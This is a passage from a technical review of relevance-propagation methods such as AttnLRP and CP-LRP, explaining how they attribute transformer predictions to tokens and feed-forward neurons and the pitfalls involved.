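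In CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues instead treat the attention weights as constants, which turns the head into a fixed weighted sum of its values. All the relevance then goes to the values, in this case 1.157 to the first and −0.157 to the second, and the queries and keys receive zero on every prompt. The implementation turns off derivatives through the attention weights and then runs input times gradient as usual.

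| Method | Values | Query | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Input times gradient passes back more than twice the relevance it receives. Ali and colleagues trace the excess to the covariance between the attention logits and the values, which enters once through the queries and once through the keys. This covariance is likely to be nonzero in practice because the model computes the logits and values from the same vectors. The excess varies from head to head, so some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

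### Earlier rules and exploding scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used LRP to measure how much each context word contributed to the hidden states of an attention-based translation model. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the paper doesn't discuss the softmax explicitly, but its method skips activation functions in general, so it presumably applies the identity rule, which passes relevance straight from each attention weight to its logit.

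Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule for the softmax too, but restored conservation in matrix products by rescaling the shares of the two factors. Since both factors start with equal totals, the rescaling halves each share and gives the same split as AttnLRP. The rest of their method is quite different. They multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, kept only the positive results, averaged them over the heads and combined the layers. This produces a map of relevant tokens but no final scores for feed-forward neurons.

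Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, studied how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. They expanded the softmax much as AttnLRP does, but divided the constant term equally among the attention logits. They also counted only positive contributions, because including negative ones produced patterns they found unreasonable. Ranking neurons this way would hide any that count against the target output.

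Both alternatives avoid losing relevance to the bias term, but they create another problem. The table below shows how each would divide the softmax's 0.5 in the original example, with the bias term's relevance shared equally in the second row.

| Softmax rule | Attention logit of 2 | Attention logit of 0 | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.276 | 0 | 0.224 |
| Bias shared equally | 0.388 | 0.112 | 0 |
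| Identity rule | 0.578 | −0.078 | 0 |

The last two rows give relevance to an attention logit of zero, and the next step back divides by that logit. Suppose the logit is zero because two query-key products, 3 and −3, cancel, and ε is one millionth. Under the identity rule, the first product would receive −0.078 × 3 / 0.000001, or about −235,000, and the second about +235,000. Logits close to zero cause the same problem, and the huge values then pass to the layers below, where they can grow further. AttnLRP avoids this because its rule multiplies by the logit, which cancels the later division.

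Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the effect by giving Llama 2-7B a passage from the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and asking how high the climbers got in 1922. They traced the "3" that follows "8," in its answer back to the tokens of the passage. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevance values stayed between −4 and 4. When they kept AttnLRP's other rules but used one of the two alternatives for the softmax, the values ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

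The two stable methods also differed. AttnLRP highlighted the correct number in the passage most strongly. CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the marker at the start of the text and highlighted some unrelated words, such as "attracts".

The experiment used one prompt and changed only the softmax rule, so it doesn't fully reproduce either of the older methods. For example, the complete 2020 translation method may not fail in the same way, because it counts only positive contributions, which stops 3 and −3 from cancelling in the denominator. Still, Achtibat and colleagues report instability in preliminary experiments with both that method and the one from Chefer and colleagues, and left them out of their benchmarks for this reason.

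### What the attention rules do to neuron scores

In the formula for a feed-forward neuron's relevance, $R_n = h_n(\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{c})$, the attention rules affect only the coefficients $\mathbf{c}$. Each later attention head can add to $\mathbf{c}$ through the value, the key and the query it computes from that position, but CP-LRP keeps only the contribution through the value.

Suppose that in "226 − 68 =", a neuron at 68 adds a vector that marks the token as the second operand. A later head at the equals sign uses this mark to find 68 and copies the number, but not the mark. Without the neuron, the head might copy something else. CP-LRP gives the neuron no relevance through this head because its vector has no effect on the value. AttnLRP can give it relevance through the key. It can also give relevance through the query to a neuron at the equals sign that helps the head find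 the second operand.

How much credit the key receives depends heavily on how concentrated the head's attention is. The key may receive a substantial share if the head puts 88% of its attention on 68, but it receives almost nothing at 99.99%, even though the neuron may be just as necessary. A low AttnLRP score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron plays no part in directing attention. To find neurons that do, a researcher could ablate candidates and measure the attention weights.

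AttnLRP also reduces the relevance assigned to information that a head copies. A neuron that affects the output only through the values of one head gets half the relevance it would get under CP-LRP, assuming the two methods treat the rest of the network alike. If the information passes through the values of three heads in succession, the neuron gets one eighth. A neuron whose vector stays in the residual stream at the final position until the end loses no relevance this way. Compared with CP-LRP, AttnLRP therefore tends to favour late neurons at the final position over early neurons at the operands, unless relevance from the query and key routes offsets the reduction. This effect comes from the equal split in the product rule and doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model depends on either group.

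Experiments comparing the two treatments have given mixed results and mostly concern input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues got better token rankings with AttnLRP's attention rules, while You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out effects in BERT. CP-LRP is enough for studying which neurons supply the content that later heads copy. It can't show which neurons control where those heads attend, because it excludes that influence by assumption.

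### Expert routers and image models

Some language models replace each feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts. At each position, a router scores the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores, and applies a softmax to those scores. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its softmax weight. This computation has the same structure as attention, with experts in place of positions, so AttnLRP uses the same rules. Half of the relevance goes to the experts' outputs, and the rest goes through the softmax to the router.

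Ali and colleagues did not cover routers, so for comparison Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by treating the router's weights as constants. In Mixtral 8x7B, which uses routers, switching only the router to AttnLRP's rules raised the share of questions where the top-ranked token was in the correct answer from 78% to 96%.

The router's rules let an earlier neuron receive credit for changing the balance between the chosen experts, but not for keeping another expert out of the selection, because the softmax covers only the chosen ones. They also halve the scores of neurons inside the experts, because the backward pass reaches the product with the router's weight before it reaches those neurons. The halving doesn't change the ranking of neurons within one expert layer, but it matters in a model that mixes expert layers with ordinary ones.

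In image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule in the linear and convolutional layers outside attention. They attribute the noisy scores that the ε-rule gives in these models to gradients that become erratic in deep networks, and suggest that language models may be less affected because text consists of discrete tokens. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to a positive output $z_j$, its share is

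$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma\,z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. For a negative output, the rule favours negative contributions instead. For contributions of 100 and −99.99, a γ of 0.25 brings the shares down from the ε-rule's 10,000 and −9,999 times the output's relevance to about 5 and −4. The cost is that the rule plays down opposing contributions, and someone has to choose γ. A grid search led the researchers to 0.25 for convolutional layers and 0.05 for linear ones, and they caution that other models may need different values.

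They also tested the γ-rule with CP-LRP's treatment of attention and found only a small difference in ordinary image transformers. When speed matters, they recommend skipping the softmax in these models, as CP-LRP does.

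## What the propagation rules assume and how they can mislead

In the documentation for LXT, their software library for AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues write that relevance values let us "know exactly how important each neuron is" for a prediction. The values are exact in the sense that the rules determine them, but the rules depend on choices, such as how to group a product and where to place zero. A different choice can change the values without changing what the model computes.

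### The order of operations

Implementation invariance is the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. Researchers had already found that older LRP rules violate it, for example when someone rearranges a network's ReLUs. You et al. showed that AttnLRP's rule for products violates it too. In their example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule splits relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication, so each number's share depends on which pair the network multiplies first.

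| Method | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Share of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal three-way split | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Achtibat and colleagues' general rule for a product of several factors splits the 24 equally, giving 8 to each of the three factors, but only if we treat the whole product as one operation. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, gives the same split. Setting any factor to zero removes the entire 24, so the three leave-one-out effects add up to 72, and no method that conserves relevance could match them.

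You et al. then looked for the same problem in a trained network. They trained a one-layer attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 85% accuracy. Without the softmax, the layer only multiplies queries, keys and values, so it can start with either the queries and keys or the keys and values. They made two versions with the same weights but different multiplication orders. Multiplying the queries and keys first gives the values half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. Multiplying the keys and values first gives the queries half.

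The two versions' relevance maps over the pixels differed, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither map agreed with leave-one-out effects, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients produced identical maps for the two versions, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out effects. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still poorly predict the effect of removing an input.

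One reply is that a trained language model has a fixed order of operations. Standard attention must calculate its weights before applying them to the values, because the softmax comes in between. You et al. acknowledge that this prevents them from running their test directly on real transformers. Some regroupings are also harmless. For example, merging two consecutive weight matrices into one doesn't change the scores of neurons before or after them, because AttnLRP follows the ordinary chain rule through linear layers.

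The principle also needs restating for neurons, because two networks can compute the same function with different neurons, and it would be strange to require identical neuron scores from them. A fairer requirement is that the same neurons, with the same activations and the same effects when changed, should get the same scores however we write the calculations between them.

AttnLRP doesn't meet this requirement either. In a Llama model, a feed-forward neuron's activation is really a product of three numbers:

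$$h_n = \text{SiLU}(a_n)\,b_n = a_n\,\sigma(a_n)\,b_n$$

The usual code multiplies $a_n$ by $\sigma(a_n)$ first, and AttnLRP then gives half of the neuron's relevance to $a_n$ and half to $b_n$. If the code multiplied $\sigma(a_n)$ by $b_n$ first, $a_n$ would receive half directly and another quarter through $\sigma(a_n)$, leaving a quarter for $b_n$. The activations would be the same, but earlier neurons that act mainly through $b_n$ would get half as much relevance from this neuron.

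Expert layers have a similar problem, because multiplying an expert's output by the router's weight halves the scores of the neurons inside that expert. The layer would compute the same result if the code applied this weight just before the expert's output matrix, but a neuron read just before that matrix would then get twice the score, because its activation would already include the weight.

The software can also affect the grouping. *Always Keep Your Promises* describes a tool that applies an LRP rule to each operation recorded during the forward pass. With such a tool, rewriting a line of code could change the scores even if the weights stay the same.

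A fixed architecture makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't show that its grouping of operations is the right one. To see how much the grouping matters, a researcher could repeat the backward pass with another valid grouping and compare the top neurons. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single operations, but they leave the rules for this to future work.

### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

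You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using short sentences from the SST dataset and longer reviews from IMDB. They masked each token in turn to calculate its leave-one-out effect on the predicted label's logit.

A separate deletion test removed tokens from most to least relevant, then started again in the opposite order. With a good ranking, the prediction collapses early in the first case and late in the second, so a larger gap between the two curves is better.

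| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out effects on SST, but the two methods are nearly equal on IMDB. AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap on SST, while CP-LRP does better on IMDB.

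The researchers then switched individual layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching only the last six of the 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.55, while switching only the first six raised it to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its errors in middle and late layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well, since switching the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20 and switching the first seven to nine gave the best results, about 0.30.

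They offer two explanations for these errors. The more convincing one is that the slope of the softmax at the current logits can poorly predict the effect of removing a token completely. The other is that LRP spreads relevance evenly over positions when all the attention logits are close to zero, but this doesn't describe AttnLRP, whose softmax rule multiplies by the logit and so assigns almost no relevance to logits near zero.

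The results are weaker evidence than the correlation of 0.52 suggests, partly because leave-one-out is a doubtful reference. Its ranking had the smallest deletion gap of the three on both datasets. A long review may express the same opinion several times, so removing one word changes little even if the words expressing that opinion together decide the outcome. The IMDB deletion test also removed tokens in blocks of 16, whereas the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens. You et al. add that masking can create inputs unlike those the model saw in training.

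The deletion results are also inconclusive. The methods differ by 0.04 on SST, but switching the attention rule in a single layer produced gaps from 0.74 to 0.93. Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on IMDB with Llama 2-7B, a much larger model, and AttnLRP did better, scoring 2.50 to CP-LRP's 1.72. The label "CP-LRP" can also refer to different implementations in different studies. Arras and colleagues note that early ones applied LRP rules only inside attention, not in the feed-forward layers. The comparison by You and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because switching the attention rule in all 12 layers of AttnLRP reproduced their CP-LRP results.

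All these experiments ranked input tokens, whose relevance passes through every attention layer. A neuron in the last feed-forward layer has no attention layer above it, so AttnLRP and CP-LRP give it the same score if their other rules match. Their scores can differ more for neurons in earlier layers. The results on BERT are a good reason to compare both methods there, but they don't show which one ranks neurons better.

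### The choice of zero

The softmax depends only on the differences between attention logits, so logits of 7 and 5 give the same attention weights and head output as logits of 2 and 0. But AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the logits, so their relevance differs between the two cases. The table uses the incoming relevance from the earlier example of a head with values of 1 and −1.

| Attention logits | Attention weights | Relevance of first logit | Relevance of second logit | Total |
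|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.276 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.276 |
| 7 and 5 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.965 | −0.689 | 0.276 |

In each row, the rule multiplies the first logit by 0.138 and the second by −0.138. These coefficients sum to zero, so adding the same number to both logits redistributes the relevance without changing the total, and checking the total can't detect the difference. Zero also has no special meaning for an attention logit. Only a logit of minus infinity removes a position completely, and a logit of zero can be the highest in the head.

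This is usually less of a problem for neuron scores than it sounds. The backward pass uses only the coefficients to continue to the queries and keys, and the coefficients don't change. If the extra 5 comes from a constant bias that the model adds to every key, the bias absorbs the additional relevance and every earlier neuron keeps the same score. The bias doesn't affect the queries either, because its contributions to the two logits cancel.

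The result is different if the extra 5 comes from a neuron. Suppose the neuron is equally active at both positions and adds 5 to both logits through the keys. Its scores are 0.345 at the first position and −0.345 at the second, which sum to zero. That sum is right if we remove the neuron at both positions, because the attention weights don't change. But if we remove it only at the first position, the logits become 2 and 5, and the head's output falls from 0.762 to −0.905.

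This neuron therefore looks unimportant if we add its signed scores across positions, but important if we add their absolute values. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses average absolute relevance to score the inputs of forecasting models. Doing the same across token positions could give a high rank to neurons that raise all of a head's logits equally, even though they don't affect where the head attends. It makes sense to decide first whether we are asking about the neuron at one position or throughout the prompt, and to combine the scores accordingly.

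### Credit for position

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers need a positional encoding to represent where each token is. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector. Llama models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between a query and a key depends partly on how far apart they are.

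Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that existing LRP methods lose the relevance of positional encodings. If a model adds a position vector to a token vector, the relevance of the sum should be divided between them, so reporting only the token's share omits the relevance of position. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position accounted for 9% to 22% of the total relevance.

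Their repair treats every token and its positions as separate inputs. For learned vectors, it applies the ε-rule to the addition:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

Here $E_i$ is an entry of the token vector, $P_i$ is the matching entry of the position vector, and $z_i$ is their sum. With rotary encodings, the repair treats each rotation in every attention layer as another input and gives it half the relevance of the rotated query and half the relevance of the rotated key. A token's final score combines its own relevance with the positional relevance from all the layers, counting only positive values.

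On film reviews with Llama 2-7B, this reduced the error in one test of token rankings by 14.5%, from 7.63 to 6.52. On Llama 3-8B, the error fell by about 8% for multiple-choice questions and 3% for next-token prediction. Part of the gain depends on how the method combines the layers. When Bakish and colleagues stopped keeping a separate positional score for each layer, the error on film reviews rose to 7.12. The score on a second measure, where higher is better, fell to 0.759, compared with 0.779 for ordinary AttnLRP.

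The theoretical example from Bakish and colleagues is less persuasive. They describe a small attention model whose query, key and value weights are all zero, so its output comes only from the positions and a constant bias. Existing LRP rules give every token zero relevance, which they consider unfaithful. But replacing any token with a different one would not change the model's output, so zero is a reasonable score for the tokens' content, though it would be misleading as a score for their positions.

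The repair for learned vectors doesn't change any neuron's score, because it divides relevance between token and position at the bottom of the network, after the backward pass has reached all the neurons.

For rotary encodings, whether assigning relevance to position changes neuron scores depends on which version one implements. Bakish and colleagues write that they keep AttnLRP's rules for everything except position. In that version, the full relevance of the rotated queries and keys continues to earlier neurons, whose scores stay the same, and half of it also counts towards position. Their proof of conservation instead assumes that position's half is subtracted from the relevance of the queries and keys. Only half as much relevance would then continue through the query and key routes, so neurons that help direct attention would lose relevance compared with neurons whose information the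 heads copy.

We don't know which version would rank neurons better, because Bakish and colleagues tested only rankings of tokens and image patches. When studying neurons, it's reasonable to treat the rotations as part of the model, because a neuron can carry information about position but can't change the angle of a rotation. To check whether a neuron's role depends on position, a researcher could add neutral words between the important tokens and see whether the neuron's score and effect change.

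### An impossibility theorem

Some criticisms apply to whole classes of attribution methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods with two common properties.

A complete method divides the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-zero input or a set of training examples. If $\phi_j$ is the attribution of input $j$, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the baseline distribution, then

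$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

If a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

The theorem concerns someone who looks at an attribution and tries to infer how the model responds to small or moderate changes in that input. It requires the baseline to include values outside the range of those changes. The possible models must also be varied enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration within that range and bend freely outside it. Under these conditions, a complete and linear method gives no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. In statistical terms, for any test based only on the attributions,

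$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the test's worst-case success rates for the two behaviours it tries to distinguish.

We can't tell from an attribution alone whether increasing the input would increase the output. Suppose a model with one input outputs 5 when the input is 1 and 2 at the baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to be 3, the difference between the two outputs. But the output could be rising as the input passes through 1, or it could have peaked between 0 and 1 and now be falling. The attribution is 3 in both cases.

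The ordinary gradient avoids this problem if the changes are small enough, because it measures the local slope. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that gradient-based methods could do better than integrated gradients and SHAP on simple tabular data, but that all the methods were close to random guessing on images.

AttnLRP doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It divides up the output without subtracting a baseline output, and bias terms absorb some of the relevance. It can satisfy the linearity requirement when a network has a separate branch for each input and adds the branches' outputs. But the theorem covers methods whose results depend only on the model's function, the input and the baseline, while AttnLRP's results also depend on how the network performs the calculation, as the different groupings of 2 × 3 × 4 show.

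AttnLRP comes closest to completeness in a ReLU network without biases, where the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output and an all-zero input gives an output of zero. But these networks are less flexible than the proof requires. For example, doubling all the inputs always doubles the output. AttnLRP also equals input times gradient in these networks, so dividing a nonzero input's score by the input's value gives the local slope.

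The scores can still be unreliable when the theorem doesn't apply, and the same kind of mistake can occur in an ordinary language model. For example, the identity rule gives SiLU a positive slope at an input of −2. That slope correctly describes how the output differs from its value at an input of zero, but the slope for a small change around −2 is negative.

The softmax rule has the opposite weakness, because the local slope can miss the effect of setting a decisive logit to zero. A neuron's relevance often passes through both rules, so its score mixes two kinds of comparison and may not correspond to any single change a researcher could make to the neuron.

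Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the practical question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) follow part of this advice. They train a ranking of components by replacing the lower-ranked ones with their values on another prompt and measuring how well the model keeps its original behaviour. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because their method directly optimises the ranking for this purpose.

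Testing every neuron separately would take a lot of compute, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has around 450,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers. AttnLRP can still be useful for producing a shortlist, provided the researcher then tests those neurons by making the change the research question is about.

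## Scoring neurons for a chosen capability

A relevance score applies to one neuron, on one prompt, for one target output. Using these scores to list the neurons for a capability requires choosing which prompts and targets to use and how to average the scores. Each choice can change which neurons rank highest.

### Prompts, counterfactuals and controls

After defining the task family, a researcher needs prompts that sample it evenly. For subtraction, this means including prompts with small and large results, since neurons like 12439 respond only to a narrow range of results. It also helps to split the prompts into three sets from the start: one for scoring neurons, one for deciding how many to keep, and one for the final test.

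The model has to be reasonably good at the task. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that if a model can't do a task, there is no specific mechanism to find. The Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models they tested did badly on a standard test of splitting sentences into phrases, so the researchers made a simpler version.

Each prompt can have a counterfactual, a prompt that differs only in the detail that changes the answer. For "226 − 68 =", this could be "226 − 67 =" or "226 + 68 =". Both keep the four-token layout, so one can compare a neuron's activation position by position. Comparing with "226 − 67 =" cancels out neurons that respond only to the minus sign, because they behave the same way on both prompts. Changing the operator keeps these neurons and cancels out those that respond only to the operands. Someone studying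 subtraction as an operation probably wants both kinds of counterfactual.

It also helps to score neurons on control prompts, such as ones where the model only has to copy a number. This identifies neurons that score highly whenever the model writes a number.

### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answer is a single letter, but models can get them right by chance. If a model can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers are lucky guesses. When the model guesses correctly, the highest-scoring neurons may simply be ones that raise the probability of a particular letter, such as B.

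Li and colleagues reduce this problem by writing three versions of each question with the options in different orders, then adding up each neuron's scores. A neuron that helps the model find the right answer should score well in all three. To measure performance, they count a question as understood only if the model gets at least two of the three versions right. A model that picks letters at random would meet this standard 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question.

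Three versions of a question don't completely remove a bias toward one letter. For example, if a neuron raises the logit of B by 3, and the target output is the correct option's logit minus the average of the other three, the neuron scores 3 when B is correct and −1 otherwise. Its scores add up to 1 over three versions if B is correct in one of them, and to zero over four versions that put the correct answer in each position once.

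Shuffling the options also doesn't reveal guesses based on their content. A model that always picks the longest option will pick it wherever it appears, so the questions have to be written so that such shortcuts don't work.

### Choosing the target output

For arithmetic, the difference between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's is usually a better target than the correct answer's logit alone, because it leaves out neurons that raise all numbers equally. The choice of wrong answer affects which neurons score highly. For "226 − 68 =", comparing 158 with 157 favours neurons that get the last digit right, while comparing it with 294, the sum, favours neurons that help the model subtract instead of add.

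In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why models fail on common benchmarks by applying AttnLRP to the wrong token's logit minus the logit of a better alternative. When they tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the 10 most supportive input tokens stayed the same. This is encouraging, but they compared input tokens, and neuron rankings may be less stable.

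They required that substituting the alternative put the model back on a correct path. They also required a logit difference above 1, because changing the number format used to run the model could shift logits by up to about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the failures passed, depending on the benchmark, mainly because many had no suitable alternative. Strict rules like these give clean targets, but the neurons identified this way come from prompts where a single token decides the outcome.

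For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues use the probability of the correct letter among the four options. Like a logit difference, this measure excludes neurons that raise all four letters' logits equally. But with AttnLRP, questions where the model gives the correct letter a probability near 1 would count least, because little relevance would pass back through the final softmax. Using the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the other three avoids this problem.

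When an answer takes several tokens, one can feed the model the whole answer, add up the logit differences at each answer position, and trace the sum in a single backward pass. However, this gives long answers more weight and may give high scores to neurons that help with spelling. If the model splits "France" into "F", "ran" and "ce", it can easily predict the last piece from the first two with little knowledge of geography.

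The alternative is to trace only the token that decides the answer, but that token can be hard to locate in free text. Tan and colleagues asked four language models to find the first wrong token in each failure, then had people check the result. At least two of the models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases on three benchmarks. Allowing a gap of up to three tokens raised this to 87% to 89%. A gap of three tokens could change the neuron scores a lot, because it means tracing a different token.

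### Running the backward pass

AttnLRP relevance equals an activation times a modified gradient, so ordinary machine-learning software can do most of the computation. The LXT library replaces some of the model's functions with versions that give the same outputs but different derivatives. The researcher runs the prompt, starts a standard backward pass from the target output, and multiplies each activation by its gradient. For feed-forward neurons, the researcher does this at the input to the layer's output matrix.

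LXT also has an older, slower version that applies the propagation rules explicitly. In that version, the values returned in place of gradients are already relevance scores, so multiplying them by the activations again would give wrong results.

LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* tutorial uses this older version to trace the prediction "dogs" through the residual stream of TinyLlama, a small language model. It sums the relevance at each position, then divides each layer's results by that layer's largest value to make the heatmap readable. A researcher ranking neurons should instead use the relevance inside the feed-forward layers and skip the scaling, because it makes scores from different layers incomparable.

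*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for LXT version 2.1, lists support for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and image transformers. It warns that relevance in Qwen 3 is skewed towards the first token and recommends contrastive explanations for GPT-2. The developers tested this version with specific releases of PyTorch and the Transformers library. Other releases may organise a model's code differently, so it's worth confirming that the replacements took effect. The page also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

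### Time and memory

One backward pass scores every neuron on one prompt, so the compute needed grows with the number of prompts. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) lists about 5,000 passes for ranking feed-forward neurons with AttnLRP, and about 2,000 for ranking whole attention heads and feed-forward layers.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The model's weights take about 16 GB at two bytes each, and their gradients would take another 16 GB. AttnLRP doesn't need those gradients, so one can turn them off. The neurons' activations on a 1,000-token prompt take nearly 1 GB, and the gradients for these activations take the same amount. If the software sums each neuron's relevance over positions as it goes, the result for the prompt takes less than 2 MB.

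A backward pass normally requires storing activations from every layer. Checkpointing stores them at only a few points and recalculates the rest when needed. A 32-layer model, for example, could save the residual stream after every sixth layer and recalculate the activations for a few layers at a time. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, the rate LXT gives, and the recalculation adds roughly one forward pass.

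Finding which earlier activations gave a neuron its relevance takes more computation, because each starting point needs its own backward pass. Tan and colleagues did this for whole residual-stream vectors and processed several starting points together. For a 754-token prompt in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, processing 16 at a time cut the time from 2.63 to 0.63 seconds but raised memory use from 42 to 644 MB. With 1,508 tokens, groups of eight were faster than groups of 16.

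### DynamicLRP

LXT needs separate code for each model family. In December 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises* introduced DynamicLRP, which instead works on the computation graph, the record of basic operations that software such as PyTorch keeps for calculating gradients. Its rules for 47 kinds of operation, such as addition and matrix multiplication, covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including a Llama model and some models that aren't transformers.

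The main difficulty is that the graph stores only what ordinary gradients need. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't save $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, a step called a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate $a$ and $b$. It then completes the division and carries the relevance forward to that point. The paths are the same each time a model runs, so saving them can speed up work on many prompts.

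On an image transformer, DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for the AttnLRP implementation, but it used more memory at its peak (1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB). Both did equally well when the developers removed image patches in order of relevance. That test skipped the softmax inside attention, so it didn't evaluate AttnLRP's softmax rule.

Even with high coverage, DynamicLRP may not reproduce LXT's neuron scores. For addition, the DynamicLRP paper suggests splitting relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If a layer adds −2 to a value of 5 in the residual stream, the ε-rule gives the layer −2/3 of the result's relevance, while this rule gives it +2/7. The layer would then appear to support the result when it opposed it. Before using DynamicLRP to rank neurons, one should check which rule it applies to these additions and change it if necessary.

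### Combining positions and prompts

The backward pass gives each neuron a separate score at every token position. *CRANE* (2026), which studies language-specific neurons, sums these scores to get one value per neuron for each prompt. The sum is useful for studying what happens when a neuron is ablated throughout the prompt. Using only the last position is simpler and may work for arithmetic, where the model computes the answer at that position, but it misses neurons whose contribution comes at earlier tokens.

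Many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, and Tan and colleagues found that this and other special tokens often receive very large relevance. They left these tokens out when scaling their results. For neurons, it makes sense to calculate the ranking with and without the first position. If the top neurons change completely, the ranking may reflect this attention pattern more than the capability.

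A prompt with a logit difference of 12 will usually produce larger scores than one with a difference of 2. Dividing each prompt's scores by its target output puts prompts on the same scale, but it greatly inflates the scores when the target is close to zero, which is another reason to set a minimum difference.

The way we average over prompts can then decide which neuron ranks first. In this invented example, three neurons have scores on four subtraction prompts and four controls:

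| Neuron | Subtraction prompts | Each control | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Signed mean minus controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 0 |

Neuron C ranks first by signed mean because it supports the answer most on average. But C does the same on the controls, so it might just help the model write numbers. Subtracting the mean control score removes C and leaves B, the only neuron that consistently supports subtraction and has no role in the control task.

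Neuron A ranks first if we ignore signs. It may raise the logits of even numbers, which would help on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half. It strongly affects every answer, but ablating it could leave average accuracy unchanged. Before discarding A, a researcher should check whether its sign follows a pattern, because the task family may then contain two groups of prompts that need separate scores.

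Subtracting control scores can also hide neurons that the capability depends on. C scores zero after this adjustment, but the model might be unable to do arithmetic subtraction without it. The adjusted ranking is right for finding neurons specific to arithmetic subtraction, while the signed mean is better for finding all the neurons that support it. The adjustment also requires scores on the two tasks to be on a similar scale, so both tasks should use the same kind of target output.

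### The contrastive score

Controls remove what a neuron does on other tasks. A contrastive score instead removes what it does on the matching counterfactual prompt:

$$S_n = \sum_t \left(h_{n,t} - h'_{n,t}\right)\left(\mathbf{v}_n \cdot \mathbf{c}_t\right)$$

Here $h_{n,t}$ is the neuron's activation at position $t$ on the original prompt, and $h'_{n,t}$ is its activation at the same position on the counterfactual. The second bracket is the neuron's coefficient from the backward pass on the original prompt. The score estimates how much the target output would fall if we replaced the neuron's activations with its counterfactual ones. Ordinary relevance is the same formula with $h'_{n,t}$ set to zero.

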